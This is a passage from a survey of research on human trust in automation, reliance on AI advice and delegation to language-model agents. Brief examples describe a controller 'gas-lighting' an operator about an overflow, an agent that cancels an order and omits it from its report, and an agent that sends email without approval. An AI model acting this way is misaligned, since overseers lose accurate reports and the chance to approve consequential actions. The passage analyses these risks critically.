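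De Visser and colleagues expect teams with little goodwill to depend more on formal work agreements. They write each agreement as a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and what the debtor owes once the condition holds. For example, a controller might owe the operator an alarm once the tank is 80% full. A machine can owe something in this sense, because an engineer can program the duty and test whether the controller carries it out.

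As with favours, though, only the supplier feels pressure to honour the agreement, so a machine can have obligations without having a stake in meeting them.

The theory includes ten propositions for researchers to test. It does not specify how to measure trust, and its predictions of better teamwork assume that both parties are sincere and benevolent. A supplier that profits from heavy use of its controller might use a record of the operator's goodwill to estimate how many failures she will tolerate.

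### Responsivity and shared goals

Erin Chiou and John Lee, who co-authored the 2004 theory, have since argued that designers should support the process of trusting rather than aim only for calibrated trust. The National Academies report adopts their model, in which a person and a machine face a series of decisions together and the outcome of each affects how they approach the next.

To analyse one of these decisions, a researcher lists each party's choices and the result of every combination, as in the delegation game. This "situation structure" shows whether the parties need to coordinate or cooperate. Suppose the operator's tank shares a supply line with a tank run by an AI agent. If the order makes no difference to either tank, the parties only need to agree on one, which is coordination. If waiting would delay the agent's tank by 5 minutes and save hers 30, letting her go first is cooperation,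 because the agent's tank loses time so that the plant saves 25 minutes overall.

The National Academies committee suggests measuring trust by this kind of cooperation. Psychologists use the term "strain test" for a situation in which one person can help another only at some cost to himself, and passing such a test strengthens trust. However, when the agent gives way, the cost falls on whoever is responsible for the other tank. The operator learns something useful about how the plant has set the agent's priorities, but she gets no evidence that the agent would make a sacrifice for her.

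The committee also wants people to be able to influence what machines do, which it calls directability. When the agent explains why it slowed the operator's pump, the explanation is more useful if she can reply that her batch will set in ten minutes and the agent then changes the schedule.

Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, try to turn these ideas into something engineers can assess. They define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, and propose five working criteria:

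- **Ability:** the machine has the resources its task requires, and gives timely notice when it doesn't.
- **Human-centred:** it anticipates the person's needs and notices when she has missed a signal.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who does what, and the machine takes initiative when appropriate.
- **Contextualization:** the machine monitors its surroundings and takes account of changes.
- **Prioritization:** it puts shared goals ahead of the person's own goals when the two conflict.

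Under the last criterion, a responsive machine will sometimes go against its operator's wishes. If the machine anticipates that the operator wants the pump to run faster but slows it for the sake of the plant, it does well on prioritization, but she may feel ignored. The criteria don't specify how much weight each should have in such a case.

Chiou and Jessica Lee acknowledged the criticism that the relational view needs testable measures. They searched for studies relevant to the criteria, chose 315 of the 2,981 articles they found for full review, and reported substantial support. But a literature review can't show that responsive machines make better teammates, and they had not yet tested their rating tool on people.

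The National Academies committee also recommends measuring distrust separately from trust. An operator may think a controller is excellent at holding the level and also suspect that someone has hacked it. A rating of five out of ten could mean that she holds both views or that she thinks the controller is mediocre. The plant needs a security check in the first case and may need a better controller in the second.

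### Repairing trust and lowering it in advance

De Visser and colleagues use "repair" to mean raising trust that has fallen too low, and "dampening" to mean lowering trust that is too high. A controller can dampen trust by warning that it may do badly with syrup or by asking for help. To repair trust after a failure, it can apologise, explain the cause, promise to improve, or deny that it was at fault.

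Their list of repair methods also includes blaming someone else, playing down the error and "gas-lighting", or denying that an error happened. These count as repair only because the definition depends on the effect on trust. If a controller persuades the operator that an overflow never happened, her trust may recover, but she is more likely to lose the next batch.

One proposal is that a machine should predict when it is about to let someone down, with the results sorted like those of a medical test. If the prediction is correct, the machine can warn the person first. If it misses a failure, it has to repair trust afterwards. If it raises a false alarm, it has lowered its standing for no reason.

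False alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose the controller fails with 10 batches in 100. It predicts 8 of those failures, but also warns about 18 of the 90 batches that go well. Only 8 of its 26 warnings are correct, and the operator may start to ignore them. It might work better to warn her only about the kinds of liquid that the controller often handles badly.

In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) describes trust repair after a failure as relatively unexplored, with most research focused on what machines say. Kroon wanted to find out whether a promise repairs trust better if the machine also gives up some of its authority.

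In Kroon's study, thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two artificial agents, one that moved around freely and one under the participant's direct control. About a third of the way through, the autonomous agents started acting without the participant's approval. Both groups of participants then received a promise to do better. In one group, the agent also lowered its own level of automation and offered the option of restricting its cooperation with the other agent. Kroon measured trust at three points and found no significant difference in trust between the groups.

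The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 15 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about one standard deviation, which is large for a change in what a machine says and does after an error. Both groups received a promise, so comparing them can't show whether the promise helped. Giving up authority may also have drawbacks, since Kroon cites earlier research in which giving a robot more authority increased people's trust and their willingness to work with it.

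### Fighter pilots and the ground-collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. It is meant to save pilots who have become disoriented or passed out under high acceleration. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation safety, reports that the system nevertheless met "fierce resistance" from pilots.

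Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots to learn what had made them trust the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. Its designers had put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. This order makes sense even for a safety system, because pilots could switch it off and lose its protection.

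Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own limit of comfort, to help establish how late the system could wait before taking over. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the point when a takeover would no longer annoy the pilot and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. If a takeover stops being a nuisance 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the system has 1.5 seconds to act.

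The test pilots also liked being able to see when the system was about to act. Two arrows on the display in front of them move together as the danger grows. When the system takes over, it levels the wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, as pilots train to do.

The system's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system always to save them may fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrows to judge how low they can go. If the system prevented 98% of crashes however pilots flew, they would have to get into situations that would otherwise end in a crash fifty times as often to cancel out its benefit. But the 98% figure comes from accidents among pilots who did not have the system, and it might not apply to pilots who take new kinds of risk.

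The interviews show what these pilots valued, but not how much each feature contributed to their trust. Test pilots had also seen the system work many times, whereas an ordinary squadron pilot may never need it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore studied operational F-16 pilots in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Their interviews covered the pilots' own experience, the stories they had heard and the system's reputation.

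Some of those stories were about pilots and aircraft the system had saved. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes press coverage of the first F-16 the system was credited with saving, over Syria, and says researchers hoped for more such articles. In 2016 the system saved a trainee who had lost consciousness. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he later visited the engineers and test pilots who had developed it, and the Air Force released the cockpit footage. Lyons says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots did not really like the system at first, but it had saved four of them since 2014.

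These accounts plausibly changed pilots' minds, because pilots know each other and can easily imagine being in the same position. ASASI lists the system's visibility among the things that fostered trust. But pilots were also getting used to flying with the system during those years, so the saves may explain only part of the change. Pilots mainly worried that the system would interfere when it wasn't needed, and a save shows only that it acts when it should. Hundreds of uneventful flights are better evidence that it doesn't interfere, but they are less interesting to recount.

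In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), Wang, Hou and colleagues review more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 to examine how trust forms, lasts or declines. They criticise older models for treating trust as static, and discuss how changing conditions alter both a person's trust and the level of trust at which that person changes behaviour.

#### Whether one bad drone spoils the rest

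Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, had 161 students supervise four simulated drones that identified targets as friendly or hostile. In one version all four drones were always right, and in the other, one was right only 70% of the time. Students who weren't told how accurate the drones were, and got no feedback, gave similar trust ratings to the less accurate drone and the three perfect ones. Those who had this information rated the drones more appropriately, although it didn't help their performance as much.

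Fighter pilots may be more likely to judge each drone separately. In a study that Lyons described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, an unreliable drone did not reduce pilots' trust in similar ones. He stressed that this was a single study that needed replication. The pilots' experience or the more realistic scenarios might explain the difference.

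### When the machine has to trust the person

In de Visser and colleagues' model, the robot also takes a "trust stance" towards the person. It may follow her advice if its stance is open, but not if it is closed. They describe a robot arm, built by Chen and co-workers in 2018, that estimated how much its human partner trusted it and moved a critical object only once that trust was high enough. To decide whether to hand a person a task, however, a machine needs to estimate her reliability.

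The simplest method starts with a uniform belief, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, the estimated chance that she succeeds next time is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If the operator has succeeded in 8 tasks out of 10, the estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. This is lower than her success rate of 0.80 because the starting belief pulls the estimate towards one half, and ten tasks provide little evidence to offset it. With 80 successes in 100 tasks, the estimate would be 0.79.

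Suppose a controller gives her a tank only if her chance of success is above 0.8, the threshold she applied to her colleague. If her chance is 0.75, the controller keeps the tank. She would need four more successes to pass 0.8, but she can't earn them while the controller does all the work. She is in the same position as the good controller that the night operator never switched on. The plant could let her build a record on rinsing water, where mistakes do little harm, though success with water is weaker evidence of how she would handle solvent.

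The tasks the controller assigns can also bias its estimate of the operator's reliability. Suppose she succeeds with 95% of thin batches and 70% of thick ones, and the controller gives her only thick ones. Its estimate of her success rate will settle near 70%, and it will then wrongly keep thin batches from her too. Separate records for each liquid would prevent this. She should also be able to correct the record, because a stuck valve can make a good operator look careless.

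It is debatable whether such a controller trusts her. The controller estimates how she will perform and acts on that estimate, but the plant bears the loss if she fails. If trust requires the trustor to be vulnerable, the plant is the trustor and the controller only supplies the estimate.

In trust games, language models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. A plant that let a language model decide how much work to give an operator would therefore have to check that those decisions depended on the operator's record rather than on the wording of the instructions.

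### The dispute over the word "teammate"

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues that words such as "team" and "trust" lose part of their meaning when engineers apply them to machines. The idea of vulnerability tends to disappear first. When the ground-collision system fails, the pilot may die, but the system has nothing to lose. A voice or eye contact can also lead people to expect abilities that a machine doesn't have. An operator who hears that the controller is her teammate may expect it to mention a sticking valve without being asked, as a colleague would.

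One reply is that people treat machines socially whatever anyone calls them, so designers should plan for it. CSET's *Trusted Partners* describes human-machine teaming as fundamentally a relationship, in which the person, the machine and their interactions all shape trust. Shaw concludes that a better social relationship between people and autonomous systems can improve their joint performance. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* itself cites research in which people teamed up as easily with robots as with other people, and warns that machines will remain mere tools if designers neglect the social side. It discusses banning human terms for machines but predicts that a ban would fail, and instead proposes spelling out what those terms leave out when applied to machines.

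It also describes an experiment in which Walliser and co-workers had participants treat a partner either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. Participants in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and sent as many to a machine as to a person. But they acknowledged messages and discussed performance only when their partner was human. They seem to have cooperated with the machine without treating it entirely as a colleague.

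But the number of messages doesn't show whether people expected too much of the machine. A plant could test that by describing the same controller as a teammate to some operators and as a tool to others, then introducing a fault that the controller can't detect. If the first group took longer to notice the fault, calling the controller a teammate would be harmful, even if those operators got on much better with it.

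## Measuring whether people rely on AI advice when they should, since 2000

Researchers need to measure misplaced reliance to find out whether calling a machine a "teammate" leads people to expect too much of it. For years they usually used questionnaires about trust. Newer experiments compare what people do when the AI is right with what they do when it is wrong.

### A questionnaire built from words

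In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust. They wanted to start from what ordinary people mean by "trust". Their own questionnaire, published in a journal in 2000, became the most widely used in the field.

Jian and colleagues began with seven graduate students of linguistics or English, who described trust and distrust in writing and judged which of 138 words had to do with trust. Next, 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or to distrust, thinking of people, of machines or of trust in general. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of every pair among 30 of the words, 435 pairs in all. The team grouped similar words into clusters and turned the clusters for machines into 12 statements, such as "The system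 is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements express distrust, so researchers reverse those ratings before adding up all 12.

This is a thin basis for such a popular tool. Only ten of the 30 people compared the words with machines in mind, and they judged only the words, not the finished statements or any actual machine. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the questionnaire skews answers towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. If a plant's operators give their pump controller an average of 5 out of 7, part of that score may come from the questionnaire. The bias matters less when a researcher compares two controllers, provided it raises both scores equally.

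Later tests of trust measures have had more favorable results. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 540 people short descriptions of AI systems, including a self-driving car and a virtual assistant. Some read about a system that performed well or behaved with integrity, and others about one that did not. Trust scores differed between the good and bad versions by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. In the study that varied performance, a model that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the system. In Patton's review, by contrast, trust explained only about 2% of the variation in what people did. McGrath and colleagues' participants only imagined using the system, and they stated their intentions straight after answering the trust questions, which probably strengthened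 the link between the two sets of answers.

### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Reversing the distrust ratings makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought they had shown this, because the more closely people linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust. For machines, the correlation was −0.95.

But that correlation shows only that people connect the word "honesty" with trust and the word "deception" with distrust, not that someone who trusts a particular controller has no distrust of it.

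When people rate actual systems, their answers about trust and distrust tend to form two separate groups. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people who had worked with a simulated autonomous vehicle. After reverse-scoring the distrust statements, they found correlations of 0.54 to 0.76 between distrust statements, 0.57 to 0.90 between trust statements, and only 0.25 to 0.54 between distrust and trust statements. An earlier study of 60 students also found two factors, as did McGrath and colleagues.

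Wright and colleagues threw out questionnaires in which a person gave mostly the same rating to the trust and distrust statements, on the grounds that such answers contradict each other. This strengthens their result, because it removed some of the people most likely to feel both, and the answers still split into two factors. The wording may explain part of the split, though. All five distrust statements are negative and come at the start, so people who dislike agreeing with negative statements would answer them alike whatever they thought of the machine. Still, it seems safest to report the two scores separately, in line with the National Academies committee's advice.

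### Why a trust score can't show misplaced trust

Suppose an AI adviser now helps the operator decide whether to release or reject each finished batch, and she rates her trust in it at 6 out of 7. We can't tell from the rating alone whether her trust is justified, because she could give the same score to an adviser that is nearly always right or to one that is right only half the time.

Comparing how often people follow an adviser with how often it is right doesn't show whether they rely on it when they should. Suppose the adviser is right about 80 batches in 100, and two operators each follow it 80 times. Both seem perfectly calibrated. But one rejects the 20 wrong recommendations and gets all 100 batches right, while the other rejects 20 of the right ones and gets only 60 right.

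Researchers who measure only trust can also misjudge changes in reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, people's trust ratings fell more than their reliance did. When Holland and colleagues tested their colour-identification aid, reliance changed but trust didn't.

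### Answer, advice, answer again

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a design from research on human advisers. A participant answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The first answer shows what she would have done alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether she followed good advice or already agreed with it.

Schemmer and colleagues use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. They define two ratios:

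- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which she switches.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which she stays with her answer.

Take 100 batches, each of which the operator must either release or reject.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Batches | What she does | Right in the end |
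|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Stays in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6 and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4. She ends with 76 right answers, more than the 70 she had on her own but fewer than the AI's 80. An older method would count how often she ended up right when the AI was right, which is 72 times out of 80, or 90%. That figure is high mostly because she already had the right answer in 60 of those 72 cases.

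The two ratios also show that this operator can't tell good advice from bad, because she switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. Switching at random 60% of the time would have given her the same score on average. Her score rises from 70 to 76 only because the AI is right in two thirds of their disagreements, and she would have reached 80 by always switching. In general, the two ratios add up to 1 for anyone who switches at random, so a sum above 1 is evidence that a person can tell which advice to follow.

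To beat the AI, she must save more batches by overruling its mistakes than she loses by overruling its correct advice. If *A* is her relative AI reliance, *S* her relative self-reliance, *a* the number of cases that only the AI gets right and *h* the number that only she gets right, the condition is

*Sh* > (1 − *A*)*a*.

Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 8, so she finishes four batches behind the AI. If she kept switching in 12 of the 20, she would have to stay in at least nine of the ten to beat it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Beating the AI is enough when the AI is the better of the two. When the person is better, she must also gain more from switching than she loses, or *Aa* > (1 − *S*)*h*.

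Neither ratio covers the ten batches that the operator and the AI both get wrong. This gap matters because an operator who has doubts about a batch may stop checking it once the AI agrees with her. Some researchers therefore classify all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which only two took that approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, and ten used the older kind of measure.

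### Whether explanations help

Explanations ought to help people spot bad advice. If an AI adviser says it rejected a batch because of the colour, and the operator knows the lamp above the tank is faulty, she can overrule it.

Schemmer and colleagues tested whether people rely on AI advice when they should by asking 200 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged the same 16 reviews before and after seeing the AI's advice, and earned 12 cents for every correct answer. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

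Relative AI reliance, the rate at which people switched to right advice, rose from 29.6% without the highlighting to 38.9% with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance, the rate at which they rejected wrong advice, barely changed, at 71.9% and 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance in the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But that group switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, so its members mostly just kept their first answers. The group with highlighting switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after advice in the group with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points in the other, but people with highlighting still didn't do significantly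 better than people alone.

These people lost little accuracy by sticking with their own answers, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right only half the time. Across all the reviews it was right 86% of the time, so people that stubborn would have rejected a lot of good advice.

The explanations had no effect on trust, which averaged 4.5 out of 7 without them and 4.4 with them. People who trusted the AI more had slightly higher relative AI reliance and slightly lower relative self-reliance. Dermatologists who trusted an AI more had also accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice. So raising trust would make people less likely to reject right advice but more likely to accept wrong advice.

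Other explanations have made people rely more on the AI in general. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had a relative AI reliance 0.3% to 32.9% higher than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI. But their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain, but the directions are what one would expect if examples persuade people whether or not the AI is right.

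#### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can explain their advice in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read and believe than highlighted words. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

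The paper warns against reading this small, apparently harmless gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If explanations make people follow an adviser a little more often whatever it recommends, they improve people's results as long as the adviser is usually right, but would do harm if it got worse.

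*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that showing people the evidence behind an AI's explanations might work better. Its participants could use both the explanations and the evidence. Those who used the explanations more also reported relying on the AI more (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the evidence more reported relying on it less. Perhaps reading the evidence made people more careful, or perhaps people who already doubted the AI looked for evidence. An experiment that gave only some people access to the evidence could distinguish between these possibilities.

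Another idea is to show explanations only when they are likely to correct an error. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing explanations that support the AI's advice when a user's trust is low, because earlier studies found that people accept plausible explanations without checking their logic. The hope is that a sceptical user will read the explanation critically and reject good advice less often, without accepting bad advice much more often. This seems sensible unless the user's trust is low because the AI has just made several mistakes, in which case a fluent argument for its advice could persuade her to rely on it when she shouldn't.

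### Confidence displays and answering first

In principle, an adviser that shows how confident it is should be more useful than one that explains its advice. In the earlier example, the operator and the AI disagree on 30 batches where one of them is right. Suppose the AI reports high confidence on 15 of the 20 that only it gets right, and on two of the ten that only she gets right. If she switches to the AI's answer only when its confidence is high, she gains 15 batches and keeps eight. With the 60 that both get right, that makes 83, more than either gets right alone.

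Raees and Papangelis list displays of the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. A display can fail because the AI often reports high confidence when it is wrong, or because the person ignores the display or doesn't know what to make of "70% sure". A better display would fix only some of these problems. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which adapting the explanation to the AI's confidence did improve reliance, so systems may need to use confidence to change what they show people rather than just display it as a number.

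Requiring people to answer before they see the advice has a better record. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they can accept a ready-made answer. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the measures with a positive influence. Their review records the direction of these effects but not their size.

Reducing one kind of mistake doesn't guarantee better decisions overall. Suppose the operator would side with the AI in 60% of their disagreements if she saw its advice straight away, but in only 30% if she had to answer first. Answering first would reduce the number of times the AI misleads her from six to three among the ten batches that only she gets right. But it would also reduce the number of times she accepts the AI's correct advice from 12 to six among the 20 batches that only it gets right, so her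 total of correct decisions would fall from 76 to 73. Answering first helps only if it makes her better at telling when the AI is right, or if she had been relying on an AI less accurate than she is.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review had people answer before seeing the advice, because the newer ratios can't be calculated without a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may itself reduce overreliance and could explain why their participants switched so rarely. An operator who sees the AI's recommendation as soon as she opens the file may therefore rely on it much more than she would in such an experiment.

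There are other reasons to doubt that the results carry over to working life. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, and the AI was simulated in seven. People also put in more effort when a mistake would have consequences for them, so they are less likely to follow an AI blindly when writing an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet.

### Whether people and AI do better together

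In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

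People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The operator with 76 right answers fits both findings. If accuracy were all that mattered, using only the stronger of the two would have given better results in the typical experiment.

The standard the pair has to beat is slightly too high, because measured scores include some luck and the higher of two scores tends to include more of it. This could account for part of a difference as small as −0.23. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

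It matters a great deal who is better to begin with. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
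| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who sided with the AI at random in 78% of disagreements would get the 69% in the hotel task. Random switching could not produce the 90% in the bird task, because it always gives a result between the person's score alone and the AI's. The people looking at birds must sometimes have known when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it. If so, leaving the final decision to a person will improve accuracy less often as AI overtakes people at more tasks, though there may still be legal, ethical or safety reasons to do it.

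Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should give them less attention. The experiments being compared differed in many other ways, so a particular explanation may still help with a particular task. But the result makes it unlikely that adding explanations would improve performance in general.

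The type of task mattered more. Pairing lowered performance when the task was to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) but seemed to raise it when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of language models, which are made for creating text, so the figure for creative tasks is the most likely to be out of date.

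Vaccaro and colleagues suspect the usual arrangement is at fault. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision, so both often did the whole task. They suggest giving each party the parts of the task it does better. Only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance. Their average gain over the better party alone was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

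## Delegating tasks to language-model agents, since 2023

By 2023, programs such as AutoGPT could use a language model to break a goal into steps and carry them out through other software. A plant operator can notice that an AI adviser has recommended the wrong valve before she orders it, but if an agent places the order, she may not find out until the valve arrives. Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents*, considered agents safer when they only read data and thought a person should often approve any changes an agent makes.

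Many agents now have broad permissions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in late 2025, runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and change files, browse the web, run commands and send messages. Tasks have also become longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours, according to The Decoder's February 2026 article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

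The longer a task is, the more likely an agent is to make a mistake somewhere in it. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 50 right only 61% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects some of its mistakes will do better, but each mistake affects real files and accounts until it is corrected.

### From the goal to the chance to undo

Suppose the operator asks an agent to replace a sticking valve. She is vulnerable in a different way at each step.

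| Step | At the plant | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get a new valve here by Friday" | The agent pays triple for fast delivery, because she didn't mention cost |
| Permissions | She gives it her email and the plant's purchasing account | It can buy anything the account can buy |
| Plan | Find the part number, compare suppliers, order | The plan looks sensible but has the wrong part number |
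| Approvals | It asks her before paying | She clicks "yes" without reading, or it doesn't ask about a step that matters |
| Report | "Valve ordered, arriving Thursday" | It leaves out that it cancelled another order to free up money |
| Undo | She can cancel within an hour | She can't take back an email it sent to the supplier |

A user can trust an agent with some steps more than others. If it takes 50 actions and only five are costly or hard to reverse, the user can approve those five and let it do the rest alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues similarly that developers can decide how much an agent does alone, however capable it is.

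### Which actions people want to approve

In the study that introduced the term "delegation regret", *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks. They all knew chatbots, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. After each task they gave ratings from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
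| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told it to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review. Most students thought the email itself was adequate or good, so their complaint was about the lack of permission. Eight were also surprised, though less strongly, to find that the agent had saved their schedule as a file.

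The researchers suggest that people want more control over irreversible actions that others will see than over high-stakes actions. A mistake in the assignment check could have lowered a student's grade, yet few people wanted the agent to ask first. But the agent only named the file to submit, so the student still made the final decision. The email also had the lowest success rating, which may explain some of the drop in trust. Low success is a poor explanation for the demand for approval, because the schedule had the second-lowest success rating and one of the lowest ratings for wanting approval.

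The researchers say that the students "calibrated" their trust to each task, but the study didn't measure how reliable the agent was at each one, so the ratings show that trust was specific to the task, not that it was accurate. The students used a test email account and invented documents, so a bad email couldn't really embarrass them. With their own accounts, they might have wanted even more control.

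### Reviewing a plan before it runs

An agent can avoid some surprises by showing its plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation, and the researchers studied the effects of involving people in each stage.

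People improved the results by repairing some bad plans and catching some errors during execution, though in some tasks they made the plan worse. Taking part didn't help them judge when to trust the outcome, possibly because wrong plans often looked plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort and made them less confident in their decisions.

A plan to buy a valve looks just as plausible with the wrong part number, so the operator has to compare the number with the label on the old valve to catch the mistake. A plan may be more useful for catching steps she wouldn't allow, since the students would have seen "send the email" in it and known what was coming.

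### How approval habits change with experience

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve each action in advance, or let the agent act and interrupt it when something looks wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of a study by Anthropic, reports that new users interrupted in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in a larger share.

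Experienced users approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, from checking every action before it happens to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Interrupting suits programming because a developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but it wouldn't have helped the students, whose email had already gone out.

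The figures don't show that experienced users supervise better, because they don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike the agent probably stop using it, so those who remain may have been more willing to let it work alone from the start.

Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it is better for comparing users than for tracking how one user's habits change.

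### How delegating changes the delegator's conduct

Delegating can also change how people treat each other. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, had groups of six play a game that resembles preventing climate change. Each player starts with 40 units of money and pays 0, 2 or 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they have a 90% chance of losing it all. A player who pays 2 every round contributes a fair share and keeps 20, but one who pays nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference.

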